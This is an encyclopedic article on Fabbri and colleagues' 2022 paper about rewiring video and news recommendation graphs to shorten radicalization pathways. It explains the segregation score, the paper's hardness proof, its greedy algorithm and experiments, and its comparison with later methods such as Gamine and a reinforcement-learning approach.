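# Rewiring Video Recommendations to Reduce Radicalization Pathways: The 2022 Paper by Fabbri, Wang, Bonchi, Castillo and Mathioudakis

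## Radicalization pathways and the segregation score

*Rewiring What-to-Watch-Next Recommendations to Reduce Radicalization Pathways* (2022) is a computer science paper about the lists of suggested videos that sites such as YouTube show beside the video being watched. Francesco Fabbri, Yanhao Wang, Francesco Bonchi, Carlos Castillo and Michael Mathioudakis wanted to keep viewers from getting stuck in long runs of extremist videos while changing very few of the suggestions. They treat a site's recommendations as a network and measure the average number of clicks needed to get from each harmful video to a neutral one. Then they search for the few replacement suggestions that most reduce the highest of these averages. The paper won the Best Paper Award at the ACM Web Conference 2022 in Lyon, in the Web and Society track, according to the conference's *Best paper Awards and Honorable Mentions*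 (2022).

Fabbri led the work as a doctoral student at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, as Castillo notes in *Algorithmic Fairness*, an online list of projects; Bonchi and Castillo supervised the thesis. The three had already written two papers together, with other co-authors, on "people you may know" suggestions on social networks. Fabbri, Bonchi and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Homophily on Disparate Visibility of Minorities*, found that how visible these suggestions make a minority depends largely on homophily, the tendency of people to link to others of their own group. Fabbri, Croci and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems*, then simulated twenty rounds of suggestions, some of which users accepted and others they rejected. A minority whose members linked mostly to each other could end up with more than its share of exposure, while one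 whose members linked mainly to outsiders got less. With some of the recommenders, most suggestions soon pointed to a few star accounts. The 2022 paper concerns networks of videos instead of people, but homophily again causes the problem, because a system that recommends similar things will tend to link extremist videos to one another.

### What counts as a pathway

A what-to-watch-next recommender offers a short ranked list of videos to follow the one now playing, typically ones similar to what the viewer has already watched. Platforms like it because people watch more, and so see more advertising. The similarity is usually harmless, but in the University of Helsinki's *A study proposing better algorithms to avoid radicalization won Best Paper Award*, Mathioudakis described a hypothetical case where it could do harm. Somebody watches a conspiracy video about the war in Ukraine, the platform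 recommends only more of the same, and the viewer never comes across fact-checked reporting.

Fabbri and colleagues call such a run of recommendations, leading from one radical item to the next, a radicalization pathway. A viewer can follow one without having looked for radical content. The researchers take their definition of radicalization from the psychologists McCauley and Moskalenko (2008), who defined it by both function and description in *Mechanisms of Political Radicalization*. By function, it is growing preparation for, and commitment to, conflict between groups. By description, it is a "change in beliefs, feelings, and behaviors" that increasingly justifies violence between groups and demands sacrifice for one's own group.

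This definition sits a little awkwardly on the model. McCauley and Moskalenko were writing about people, and of the twelve mechanisms they distinguished, ten work through identification with a group and reaction to a perceived threat against it. The model of Fabbri and colleagues has no groups or threats in it, and the only things it labels radical are videos. There is a second mismatch too. The authors worry about viewers drifting towards "more and more radicalized content", which suggests a climb, but a model with two labels has nothing to climb. It can represent how long a viewer stays among radical videos once there, which is narrower. (Whether YouTube really moves people along such pathways is a separate, empirical dispute.)

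### From lists to a random walk

The model starts with n items, which can be videos or news articles. Each ordered pair of items (u, v) has a relevance score between 0 and 1, which represents how likely someone who has just watched u is to be interested in v.

Beside each item, the site shows the d most relevant other items, ranked by score. The number d is the same for every item and depends on a practical limit, such as how many suggestions fit in the app's window. In the recommendation graph, each item is a node and each recommendation is an arrow. The graph has n nodes and n·d arrows, with exactly d arrows leaving each node. The number of arrows pointing to a node varies, from none for an obscure video to possibly thousands for a popular one.

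After watching u, the viewer picks one of the d recommended items, and the probability of each pick depends only on the item's position in the list. The probabilities add up to 1 and never increase down the list. They may decrease, as they would if viewers mostly click near the top, but the model also allows them to be equal. Relevance therefore affects the viewer's choice only through the ranking. A two-item list with relevance scores of 0.9 and 0.89 gives the same click probabilities as one with scores of 0.9 and 0.2.

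Every item is labeled either harmful or neutral. For YouTube, the labels are based on *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* by West, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2020), who sorted the videos of 349 channels into four types. Fabbri and colleagues count three of these as harmful: the alt-right, a white-nationalist fringe; the alt-lite, whose members entertain alt-right ideas but disown open white supremacy; and the "intellectual dark web", a loose set of commentators and academics known for discussing controversial subjects. Videos from ordinary media channels are neutral. Putting all three groups under one label is a big simplification. Fabbri and colleagues did this because the 2020 study had found that the groups' audiences and content overlap, but Fabbri (2022), in a summary with the same title as the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, called binary labels "a strong assumption"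 and proposed scores between 0 and 1 as a follow-up.

A viewing session is then a random walk on this graph. The viewer starts at some item, picks a recommendation, moves to that item and picks again. In this model, the viewer has no memory or preferences, never searches and never ends the session.

### The score and its formula

The segregation score z of a harmful video is the expected number of steps a random walk starting there takes to first reach a neutral video. Since the last step lands on the neutral video, z is also the average number of harmful videos the viewer watches, counting the first. A harmful video whose recommendations are all neutral has the lowest possible score, 1. The authors try to lower the maximum segregation Z, which is the largest z of any harmful video in the graph.

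The scores depend on one another. From any harmful video the viewer takes one step, and if that step leads to another harmful video, the viewer now faces that video's score. So the z of a video equals 1 plus the average z of its recommendations, weighted by the click probabilities, with neutral recommendations counting as zero. There is one such equation for each harmful video, and solving them all together gives

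z = (I − M_hh)^(-1)·1

Here z is the column of scores. M_hh is a table with one row and one column for every harmful item, and the entry in row u and column v is the probability of moving from u to v in one click. I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The exponent −1 means the matrix inverse, and the final 1 is a column of ones. Multiplying by it adds up each row of the inverse.

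The entry in row u and column v of the inverse is the expected number of times that a walk from u visits v before leaving the harmful videos, so each row sums to the expected total number of harmful videos watched. The inverse exists only if every harmful video has some route out, even an indirect one. If a group of harmful videos recommended only one another, a walk that entered the group would never leave, and the expected number of steps would be infinite.

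Take three harmful videos a, b and c, each with two equally likely recommendations. Video a recommends b and c, video b recommends a and c, and video c recommends a and a neutral video. The equations are:

- z_a = 1 + ½·z_b + ½·z_c
- z_b = 1 + ½·z_a + ½·z_c
- z_c = 1 + ½·z_a

The first two are mirror images, so z_a = z_b, and the first then reduces to z_a = 2 + z_c. Substituting the third gives z_a = 3 + ½·z_a, so z_a = 6. It follows that z_b = 6, z_c = 4 and Z = 6. The entries of the inverse break these totals down:

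| Starting video | Expected views of a | Expected views of b | Expected views of c | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2⅔ | 1⅓ | 2 | 6 |
| b | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| c | 1⅓ | ⅔ | 2 | 4 |

A walk visits c twice on average, wherever it starts, because the only exit is from c and the viewer takes it half the time.

These are averages, and a few long sessions can raise them. Half the viewers who start at c leave on their first click, and half of those who start at a leave within four clicks. The others circle between the three videos, some of them for a long time, which raises the means to 4 for c and 6 for a. Z is defined as the maximum over starting points, so it depends only on the worst one and would still be 6 if every actual viewer of these videos started at c.

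### What the score does not measure

Z depends on the links between videos and does not measure how much harmful material a site carries. If a and b each swapped their link to c for a link to a neutral video, the site would still have three harmful videos, but a viewer at any of them would have an even chance of moving to a neutral video at the next step. All three scores would be 2, and Z would drop from 6 to 2. If the site instead added a million neutral videos that none of the three recommends, the share of harmful videos would fall to almost nothing, but Z would stay at 6.

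The score also doesn't depend on how people first reach harmful content. M_hh contains no recommendations shown beside neutral videos, and the calculation treats neutral nodes as "absorbing", meaning that a walk that reaches one stays there. Suppose two sites have the same harmful videos with the same recommendation lists beside them, but every neutral video recommends video a on the first site and none does on the second. Z is 6 on both, though viewers of the first site would encounter video a constantly. Later researchers objected to the absorbing assumption because a real viewer can return to harmful videos after watching a neutral one.

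The model's imaginary viewer also has no beliefs. The click probabilities after a sixth extremist video in a row are the same as if that video had been the first. Somebody who watches six such videos in disgust, or for a school essay, counts the same as somebody who is persuaded by them. By McCauley and Moskalenko's definition, then, z measures exposure to material that might radicalize a person, and the model doesn't cover whether it does.

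### The bubble radius

Fabbri and colleagues consider *RePBubLik* (Haddadan, Menghini and colleagues, 2021) the work closest to their own. *RePBubLik* studies links between pages on the same topic, such as Wikipedia's pages on abortion or guns, and colours each page red or blue for two opposing sides. The bubble radius of a page is the expected number of steps a random reader takes from it to a page of the other colour. This is nearly the segregation score, except that the count stops at a limit of t steps, because readers don't browse forever. With a limit of ten clicks, video a in the example above has a bubble radius of about 5.3, compared with a segregation score of 6. The difference matters more for videos with high segregation scores, because the bubble radius cannot exceed ten.

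Haddadan and colleagues consider it equally a problem when red pages have no easy route to blue ones and when blue pages have no easy route to red ones, so they add links in both directions. For extremist content, that would mean sending viewers of neutral videos to alt-right ones. Fabbri and colleagues instead work in one direction only, from harmful videos to neutral ones.

The two teams also sum up a graph differently. Haddadan and colleagues define its "structural bias" as the sum of the radii of its "parochial" pages, those with a radius of at least, say, half of t. Fabbri and colleagues describe this as a sum over all nodes, which isn't quite right. Haddadan and colleagues' algorithm looks for the new links that bring the largest average drop in radius across the parochial pages of one colour. In the three-video example with a limit of ten clicks, a and b are parochial, c is not because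 its radius is about 3.5, and the harmful side contributes about 10.5 to the total. This total can fall a long way while one page stays just as isolated. Z avoids that problem because it falls only if the worst-placed video improves, but a change that helps hundreds of middling videos may not lower Z at all.

The last difference comes from the kind of site each team had in mind. Haddadan and colleagues add links, which suits an encyclopedia, where an editor can usually fit one more into an article. The new link takes some share of the clicks, and the old ones divide the rest in their former proportions. A recommendation list has d slots, all of them full, so Fabbri and colleagues instead replace a harmful video with a neutral one, which takes over its slot and click probability. The site's own scores had rated the removed video at least as relevant as its replacement.

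## Choosing which recommendations to replace

Fabbri and colleagues allow a site to change only a small number k of recommendations, such as 50, in the whole graph. Each change, or rewiring, removes a harmful video v from the list beside a harmful video u and puts a neutral video w, which was not already on that list, in the same position. Their k-Rewiring problem is to find the k rewirings that lower the maximum segregation Z the most while keeping at least a share τ (tau) of every list's original relevance.

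The limit on relevance is essential because viewers in the model choose recommendations by position alone. Without it, a link to an unrelated video, such as a cake recipe, would count as a good way to lead viewers away from extremist videos.

### The relevance constraint

The researchers score each list by its discounted cumulative gain (DCG), a common measure for ranked lists in which items near the top count for more:

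DCG(u) = Σ s_uv / (1 + log₂(1 + i))

The sum runs over the d videos on u's list, s_uv is the relevance of video v to someone who has just watched u, and i is v's position. The first video's relevance is divided by 2, the second's by about 2.58 and the tenth's by about 4.46. Dividing the DCG of the changed list by that of the original gives the share of relevance kept, and this share must be at least τ. (The paper calls it the "quality loss", which is confusing, since higher is better.)

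Suppose a list has two videos with relevance 0.9 and 0.8. Its DCG is 0.9/2 + 0.8/2.58, or about 0.76. Replacing the second video with a neutral one of relevance 0.7 lowers the DCG to about 0.72, which is 95% of the original and meets a threshold of τ = 0.9. A replacement of relevance 0.5 would keep only about 85%, which is below the threshold.

The same neutral video of relevance 0.7 could not take the first slot, because the list would then keep only 87% of its relevance. If viewers click mostly near the top, the rewirings that would help them most are also the hardest to make within the constraint.

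Longer lists leave more room for replacements. In a list of ten equally relevant videos, each of the bottom six slots carries less than a tenth of the DCG, so even a completely irrelevant video could take any one of them at τ = 0.9. The constraint limits the loss of relevance across the whole list but doesn't guarantee that each new recommendation is relevant. The share of DCG that must be kept is always measured against the original list, so a second replacement in the same list has less room than the first.

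### Why the problem is hard

Fabbri and colleagues prove that k-Rewiring is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size), and finding one would prove that P equals NP. Their proof shows that a polynomial-time algorithm for k-Rewiring would also give one for vertex cover, a known NP-hard problem.

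The vertex cover problem is to decide whether a network of points (vertices) joined by lines (edges) has a set of k vertices that together touch every edge. In a triangle, the smallest cover has two vertices, because one vertex touches only two of the three edges and any two vertices touch all three.

The proof turns such a network into a recommendation graph. It creates a harmful node for each edge and each vertex, then adds two more harmful nodes, h₁ and h₂, and two neutral ones. Every harmful node has two equally likely recommendations:

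- an edge-node recommends the vertex-nodes at its two ends
- a vertex-node recommends h₁ and h₂
- h₁ and h₂ both recommend the two neutral nodes

A walk reaches a neutral node in one step from h₁ or h₂, two steps from a vertex-node, and three steps from an edge-node. So Z = 3, and every edge-node is tied for the maximum.

For the triangle, suppose the site rewires one vertex-node by replacing h₁ with a neutral node. That vertex-node's score drops from 2 to 1.5, and the two edge-nodes that recommend it drop to 2.75. But the third edge-node stays at 3, so the maximum score, Z, does too. Rewiring an edge-node instead lowers that node to 2 but leaves the other two at 3, so no single rewiring lowers Z. Rewiring two different vertex-nodes lowers Z to 2.75, because the edge-node between them falls to 2.5 and the other two fall to 2.75.

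The same is true of any network. Z falls below 3 only if the rewirings help every edge-node, and k rewirings can do this only if k vertices cover all the edges. Rewiring edge-nodes directly doesn't change this requirement, because rewiring a vertex-node at one end of the edge would help the same edge-node. An algorithm that always found the best k rewirings could therefore be used to determine whether a cover of size k exists.

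The paper's second hardness result is that the problem is NP-hard even to approximate "within any factor". The best possible reduction in Z is above zero exactly when a cover of size k exists. A fast algorithm that guaranteed just a millionth of the best reduction would therefore lower Z only when there was such a cover, and always when there was one, so checking whether Z had fallen would be enough to solve vertex cover.

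### Reductions and final scores

This is less discouraging if solutions are judged by their final score instead of by how much they reduce Z. In the triangle, the best two rewirings bring Z to 2.75, and doing nothing leaves it at 3. Doing nothing achieves none of the possible 0.25 reduction, so it fails every guarantee on the reduction, but its final score is only 9% worse than the best. On every graph in the proof, Z stays between 1 and 3, so doing nothing always ends within a factor of three of the best final score.

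Florian Adriaens, Honglian Wang and Aristides Gionis made the corresponding point in *Minimizing Hitting Time between Disparate Groups with Shortcut Edges* (2023). The result comes from choosing to maximise the reduction in a worst case, and neither random walks nor rewiring makes it inevitable. Coupette, Neumann and Gionis make the same distinction for their measure of harm in *Reducing Exposure to Harmful Content via Graph Rewiring* (2023). Minimising what remains and maximising what is removed have the same best set of rewirings, but an algorithm can approximate one much better than the other in some cases.

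Adriaens and colleagues try to minimise hitting times directly. A hitting time is the expected number of steps to reach a given group, so the segregation score is a hitting time. For the average hitting time between two groups, they give a greedy algorithm with a "bicriteria" guarantee: it may add more links than the budget allows, but its result is provably close to the best possible within the budget. The guarantee relies on diminishing returns, meaning that a link helps less when other links are already in place. The maximum hitting time lacks this property, much as the second rewiring in the triangle helps only because of the first. They still obtain an approximation algorithm for the maximum, partly by relating it to the asymmetric k-center problem of placing k facilities so that the worst-served customer is as close as possible when distances depend on direction.

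These guarantees don't carry over to a list of video recommendations, though, because they concern links added to undirected graphs, where a walker can cross each link both ways. Recommendations point one way, and a full list has no room for an extra one.

### Narrowing down the candidates

Finding the best single rewiring is much easier than finding the best set of k. A program could try every possible one. There are up to dn recommendations to remove and up to n neutral videos to replace each one, which makes about dn² possible rewirings. Calculating Z from scratch by inverting a matrix takes about n³ steps for each rewiring, so the total running time is O(dn⁵). With 30,000 videos and five recommendations each, that is about 10²³ steps, which would take nearly four million years at a billion steps a second.

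Most of these trials are unnecessary. Since the count stops at the first neutral video, all neutral replacements for a given recommendation lower the segregation scores by the same amount. For each harmful video u, the algorithm therefore considers only the most relevant neutral video that isn't already on u's list. If that video fails the relevance constraint in a given slot, every other neutral candidate would fail too. This leaves at most one candidate for each existing recommendation, or at most dn in all, without losing the best option.

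The shortcut also counts a neutral video as an equally good exit whether its recommendations lead straight back to u or it is surrounded by other neutral videos.

### How much one rewiring helps

The algorithm still needs a quick way to calculate the new scores. Let F be the matrix inverse used to calculate the segregation scores, so that its entry f_hu is the expected number of visits to u by a walk that starts at h. Let p be the probability that a viewer at u clicks the link about to be replaced, which leads to v, and let z′ be the scores after the rewiring.

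Take a walk from h on the old graph, and cut it each time the viewer clicks the link from u to v. The first piece ends at the first such click, or at a neutral video if the viewer gets there sooner. On the new graph, the click would have led to a neutral video, so this piece has the same average length as a new walk from h, namely z′_h. Each later piece starts at v and ends in the same way, so its average length is z′_v. The old walk visits u f_hu times on average and clicks the link on a fraction p of those visits, which gives

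z_h = z′_h + p·f_hu·z′_v

If the walk starts at v itself, h = v and the equation becomes z_v = z′_v·(1 + p·f_vu). Solving this for z′_v and putting the result back into the first equation gives the drop in the score of any harmful video h, for the rewiring o:

Δ(h,o) = z_h − z′_h = f_hu·z_v / (1/p + f_vu)

The drop is large when walks from h often pass through u, when viewers often click the link, and when v is hard to get away from. The f_vu in the denominator corrects for double counting. If walks from v tend to return to u, part of z_v comes from repeat trips through the link that the site is removing.

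In the three-video example, a recommends b and c, b recommends a and c, and c recommends a and a neutral video, with scores of 6, 6 and 4. Suppose the site replaces c's link to a. Then p = ½, z_a = 6 and f_ac = 2, so the denominator is 2 + 2 = 4. Walks from all three videos visit c twice on average, so every score falls by 2·6/4 = 3. The new scores are 3, 3 and 1. Assuming that the relevance constraint permits all five possible rewirings, the formula gives these results:

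| Link replaced | New z_a | New z_b | New z_c | New Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a → b | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| a → c | 2.8 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| b → a | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| b → c | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| c → a | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Fabbri and colleagues derive the same formula from the Sherman–Morrison formula, a standard rule for updating a matrix inverse after a simple change to the matrix. Their derivation contains a sign slip, which is in the published version as well as the preprint. Let e be a column with a 1 in row u and zeros elsewhere, and let gᵀ be the row of changes in u's click probabilities. The matrix to invert changes from I − M_hh to I − M_hh − egᵀ, so the correct update is

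F′ = F + F·e·gᵀ·F / (1 − gᵀ·F·e)

The paper's update formula has a minus sign where there should be a plus, and a plus in the denominator where there should be a minus. A program that copies it can fail. For the link from c to a, gᵀFe equals −p·f_ac = −1, so the printed denominator is zero. The final formula for Δ is still correct, because two more sign errors, made in expanding the numerator and the denominator, cancel the first two. Coupette and colleagues use the same kind of update with correct signs. The team's later summary, *Rewiring What-to-Watch-Next Recommendations to Reduce Radicalization Pathways (Extended Abstract)* (2023), omits the derivation and refers readers to the 2022 paper for the update procedure.

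### Searching from the top

Only the highest score counts towards Z, so the algorithm sorts the harmful videos by score and starts with the highest, h₁. For each candidate rewiring, it first calculates the new score of h₁. If this is still above the old score of the second-highest video, h₁ remains the maximum, because replacing a harmful video with a neutral one can never raise any video's score. The algorithm can then move on to the next candidate without checking the other videos.

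If h₁'s score falls further, the algorithm also recalculates the scores of the videos whose old scores were above h₁'s new one. The highest new score becomes the new Z. In the three-video example, replacing b → c lowers a's score from 6 to 4. Video b's score was above 4, so the algorithm recalculates it. It doesn't need to recalculate c's score, which was already 4 and can't rise.

Once the algorithm has F and the scores, finding the best single rewiring takes O(dn²) time in the worst case, because it recalculates about n scores for each of dn candidates. For the 30,000 videos above, that is 4.5 billion steps, or a few seconds at the same speed. Fabbri and colleagues report that the search usually needs only a few recalculations per candidate, so they expect a running time of O(n(d + log n)), where the log n comes from sorting.

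### Repeating the search

To choose k rewirings, the greedy algorithm finds the best single one, applies it, updates F and the scores, and searches again. It also generates new candidates for the list it just changed, since that list can now lose less relevance. It stops after k rewirings, or earlier if no candidates are left.

The algorithm first approximates F by power iteration instead of inverting the matrix exactly. Power iteration in effect adds up the series I + M_hh + M_hh² + …, whose successive terms give the chances of being at each harmful video after no clicks, one click, two clicks and so on. Each term adds at most 1 to a video's score, so a graph with scores in the hundreds needs hundreds of terms.

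The paper gives a worst-case time of O(kdn²) for all k rounds and a practical time of O(kn(d + log n)). The practical figure looks optimistic because it depends on updating both F and the scores in O(n) time after each rewiring. That is right for the scores, but F has an entry for every pair of harmful videos, and Coupette and colleagues put the time for a full update at O(n²). Full updates would still fit within the worst-case figure, but the total would exceed the near-linear practical one unless most of F's entries were zero or the program could avoid updating them.

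Each round picks the best single rewiring, but the rewirings chosen this way may not form the best set. In the three-video example, replacing either a → b or c → a lowers Z to 3, and the pseudocode keeps whichever it examines first. If it replaces a → b first, a second rewiring can lower Z to 2, the lowest value possible with two rewirings, but if it starts with c → a, the best second rewiring lowers Z only to 2.25.

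The search would do worse on the triangle graph, where each rewiring on its own has a gain of exactly zero. The pseudocode starts each search with a best gain of zero and no rewiring selected, and it accepts a candidate only if its gain is strictly greater. The search would therefore select nothing in the first round, and Z would stay at 3 even though two rewirings could lower it to 2.75. This is an inference from the pseudocode, since Fabbri and colleagues don't discuss the case, but the same thing should happen on any graph where several videos tie for the highest score and no single rewiring lowers all their scores.

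## What the experiments showed and how later methods compared

Fabbri and colleagues tested the greedy algorithm on ten recommendation graphs, six made from YouTube videos and four from news articles. Each test changed some recommendations in a stored graph and recalculated how long the model's random viewer would stay among harmful items, so no real viewers took part.

### The test data

The YouTube data came from the 2020 audit by West, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, which covered 330,925 videos and about 2.5 million recommendations recorded by a crawler. Fabbri and colleagues built three larger graphs from videos with at least 10,000 views and three smaller ones from videos with at least 100,000.

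The researchers built the recommendation lists in these graphs by matrix factorisation instead of using the lists YouTube served, because the model needs exactly d recommendations for every video. They counted how often the crawl had jumped from each video to each other one, then fitted a few hidden numbers to every video so that combining two videos' numbers roughly reproduced the count for that pair. This gave a score for every pair, including pairs the crawler never saw, and each video's list consisted of the d videos that scored highest with it. The crawl had recorded only about 7.5 recommendations per video on average, so many entries in the lists of 20 were probably guesses. The researchers also used the scores to measure relevance.

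For news, the researchers used NELA-GT, a collection of 713,000 English-language articles with reliability labels, and treated unreliable articles as harmful. They scored pairs of articles by text similarity and built one graph for each of four months, without any data on what readers clicked.

| Graph | Items | Share harmful | Recommendations per item | Starting Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, smaller | 31,524 | 48% | 5 / 10 / 20 | 589 / 719 / 328 |
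| YouTube, larger | 105,143 | 43% | 5 / 10 / 20 | 598 / 718 / 331 |
| News, August | 27,286 | 61% | 10 | 89 |
| News, September | 22,296 | 62% | 10 | 30 |
| News, October | 28,861 | 61% | 10 | 335 |
| News, November | 26,114 | 65% | 10 | 75 |

If each video lasts ten minutes, a starting Z of 589 means about 98 hours of harmful videos before the first neutral one. It implies a nearly closed group of videos, since the average chance of leaving it is 1 in 589 per click. If viewers were equally likely to click each of five recommendations, fewer than one in a hundred of the videos on such a walk would have a neutral recommendation.

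The number is also so high because the modelled viewer never quits. With a 5% chance of quitting after each video, the average session would last only 20 videos of any kind. If the chance of leaving the group is about the same at every click, a Z of 589 would fall to about 19 harmful videos.

### Results of the 2022 tests

At a relevance threshold of τ = 0.9, the algorithm lowered Z by more than 40% within ten rewirings on the YouTube graphs with five recommendations per video. Z stopped falling after about 30 rewirings because short lists allow few changes within the relevance limit. With ten recommendations per video, the algorithm lowered Z by nearly 80% over 50 rewirings, and Fabbri and colleagues describe the reduction with twenty as comparable.

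Z fell by at least 60% on all four news graphs after 20 rewirings. On the October graph, which had by far the highest starting score, Z fell by more than 80% after only four rewirings.

These percentage reductions would be smaller for a viewer who might quit. An 80% cut takes Z from 719 to about 144, but with a 5% chance of quitting after each video and the same assumption about leaving the group, the expected number of harmful videos would fall only from about 19.5 to 17.7.

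A method that needed much less computation did almost as well as the greedy algorithm on YouTube. It calculated the gain from every candidate once, on the original graph, and made the best 50 changes together. Most of its choices matched the greedy algorithm's, so repeating the search after each change seems to have added little there. But on three of the four news graphs, it stopped improving well short of the greedy algorithm's results.

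Neither random rewirings nor a method that changed only the lists of the highest-scoring videos lowered Z much on YouTube. The second result makes sense because a list that many walks pass through doesn't necessarily belong to a video with an especially high score.

The researchers also adapted *RePBubLik*, Haddadan and colleagues' method for adding links between opposing pages. They took the links it suggested and looked for existing recommendations that these could replace within the relevance limit. This version reduced Z substantially on the smaller YouTube graphs, though less than the greedy algorithm did, and did not finish within 24 hours on the larger ones. On the news graphs, it did about as badly as random changes. Fabbri and colleagues think this is partly because a few harmful YouTube videos receive most of the recommendations, while recommendations in the news graphs are spread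 more evenly. The comparison favours their algorithm because they judged both methods by Z, which Haddadan and colleagues did not design theirs to minimise.

Relaxing τ to 0.5 allowed larger reductions, especially on short lists. With five recommendations, the runs at 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99 levelled off after about 20 rewirings. The threshold made less difference with twenty recommendations. The rewirings also lowered the scores of other harmful videos, even though the algorithm targets only the video with the highest score.

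Fabbri and colleagues acknowledged two main limitations, the binary labels and the static graph. The binary labels matter a good deal for interpreting the YouTube results because they group different kinds of channels together as harmful. Coupette and colleagues later counted the categories in another version of the same data. Among the harmful videos with at least 100,000 views, 4% came from alt-right channels, 55% from alt-lite channels and 41% from intellectual dark web channels. Because the graph is static, the tests leave out how a live recommender would keep updating its lists as people clicked, which might restore the links that the algorithm had removed.

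### When neutral videos lead back

Coupette and colleagues raised a more basic objection, that the segregation score ignores everything a viewer watches after the first neutral video. Suppose a harmful and a neutral video recommend only each other. The harmful video has z = 1, the best possible score, but a viewer who starts there and has a 5% chance of quitting after each video will watch it about 10 times on average.

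Their alternative, total exposure, lets any video end the session and none of them end the count. Each item i has a harm value c_i between 0 and 1, and the viewer quits after any item with probability α. The exposure of an item is the expected sum of the harm values on a walk that starts there. Total exposure adds this up over every possible starting item:

f(G) = 1ᵀ·(I − P)^(-1)·c

P is the table of click probabilities for all items, harmful and neutral, and each row sums to 1 − α. In the two-video example, the harmful video has an exposure of about 10.3 and the neutral one about 9.7, for a total of 20.

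Total exposure also has a weakness, which its inventors acknowledge, because it treats every item as an equally likely starting point. It makes the rebuilt YouTube graphs look less alarming than Z does. On the smaller graph used by Coupette and colleagues, with five equally likely recommendations and a 5% chance of quitting at each step, the average walk included 6.5 harmful videos out of 20. Drawing 20 videos at random from the same collection would give about 8.

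### How Gamine works

Coupette and colleagues wrote a greedy algorithm, Gamine, to reduce total exposure. If it replaces the link from i to j with a link from i to k, total exposure falls by

p·a_i·(x_j − x_k) / ρ

Here p is the probability of clicking the link, a_i is the expected number of visits to i summed over all starting points, and x_j and x_k are the exposures of the old and new recommendations. The denominator, ρ, corrects for walks that return to i. A good rewiring therefore replaces a high-exposure recommendation in a frequently visited item's list with a low-exposure one.

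In the two-video example, suppose the neutral video's link to the harmful one is redirected to a third video that leads only to neutral content. Total exposure falls from 20 to 1. The 2022 algorithm cannot make this change because it edits only the lists beside harmful videos. Even if it could, the change would not lower Z, which is already at its minimum.

Calculating ρ for every candidate would be slow, so Gamine first ranks the candidates without it and then calculates the exact gain for the top 100. Coupette and colleagues also prove a kind of guarantee that the 2022 algorithm lacks. If a graph has enough "safe" items, from which no route leads to harm, greedy rewiring achieves at least 63% of the best possible reduction in total exposure. All their YouTube graphs and about two thirds of their news graphs meet this condition, but the guarantee doesn't hold under a relevance constraint.

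On YouTube, 100 rewirings halved total exposure while each list kept at least 95% of its relevance. The best reduction on news was about 30%. Harmful and neutral articles were already more mixed in the news graphs, which also had fewer very popular items whose lists could affect many walks.

### Gamine against the 2022 algorithm

Coupette and colleagues ran Gamine and the 2022 algorithm on YouTube graphs with five recommendations per video and compared them on maximum segregation (Z), the sum of all segregation scores, and total exposure. At thresholds of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, Gamine did better on all three, including Z, which the 2022 algorithm was built to lower. The 2022 algorithm stopped early because it could no longer find a rewiring that reduced Z. At a threshold of 0.5, it did better than Gamine on both segregation measures, but Gamine still reduced total exposure more, sometimes twice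 as much.

The older algorithm's results were also inconsistent. It found 100 rewirings on the smaller YouTube graph but stopped early on the larger one. When the researchers extended the harmful label to anti-feminist channels, such as those of incels and pickup artists, it could not lower Z at all.

Coupette and colleagues blame this on the use of a maximum, but their test conditions may have made it worse. They applied the 5% chance of quitting to the segregation scores too, so no score could exceed 20. In 22 of their 36 news set-ups, Z started at 19.99, which is the score of a group of harmful articles with no way out if the calculation stops after 150 terms, as theirs did. Two such groups would tie for the highest score, and the algorithm would stop at once, as in the triangle example. The wider label could have had the same effect on YouTube by classing some groups' only exits as harmful.

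The older algorithm cut maximum segregation much further than Gamine on one news graph, about the January 6 attack on the US Capitol, but did not reduce it at all on the two larger news graphs. On the January 6 graph, it did better under a stricter relevance threshold, which is surprising because a looser threshold permits every change that a stricter one does. The greedy search must have made early choices under the looser threshold that led to a worse result.

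The timings also contradict the nearly linear running time that Fabbri and colleagues reported. Coupette and colleagues measured how long each algorithm took to find one rewiring. Gamine's time grew roughly in proportion to the size of the graph, while the 2022 algorithm's grew roughly with the square of the size. They used their own implementation of the 2022 algorithm, but say that it evaluates the segregation scores as the original does.

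Gamine addresses the first limitation Fabbri and colleagues admitted because it accepts degrees of harm, but someone still has to choose the values. Coupette and colleagues tried two scales. The first rated intellectual dark web videos at 0.6, and the second rated them at 0.2 but rated anti-feminist videos 0.2 higher than the first did. On the same YouTube graph, the average exposure was 4.5 on the first scale and 2.6 on the second.

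Gamine's flexibility also has a drawback. At a threshold of 0.99, it often replaced a harmful video with one that was just as harmful or more so, because the new video led to less harm later. Such a swap may reduce total harm, but a platform would have trouble explaining why its safety measure recommended a different extremist video. The 2022 algorithm avoids this problem by allowing only neutral replacements.

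### A learned rewiring policy

In *Mitigating radicalization in recommender systems by rewiring graph with deep reinforcement learning* (2025), Berjawi, Fenza and colleagues replaced the fixed greedy rule with a program that learns by trial and error which links to change. Berjawi's doctoral thesis, *Cybersecurity and Cyber Intelligence Measures for Monitoring, Preventing, and Mitigating Radicalization Pathways* (2025), describes the method in detail.

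It uses another new score, Rad(G), which runs from 0 to 1. A simulated viewer starts at a radical item and continues until reaching three neutral ones. The program calculates the share of recommendations that are radical at each item on the way, then averages these shares over the walk and over all viewers. When a viewer's own average is above a set level, the program may replace one radical recommendation with a neutral one, and its reward is the resulting fall in Rad(G).

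The 2022 algorithm usually reduced this score faster at first, over roughly the first 25 to 30 rewirings on some YouTube graphs, and then levelled off, while the learned method kept improving. On the most complex YouTube graphs, the learned method had reduced the score about 20% more after 100 rewirings. On the August news graph, it reduced the score by about 70%, compared with 65% for the 2022 algorithm. On the October news graph, the two finished about level.

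The comparison used the newer methods' own score, which the 2022 algorithm does not try to lower, so the 2022 algorithm's early lead is quite impressive. Its later plateau may come from its relevance constraint, which eventually rules out further changes. Berjawi describes no such constraint on the learned method. The thesis also concludes that engagement remained stable, but the experiments report only Rad(G).

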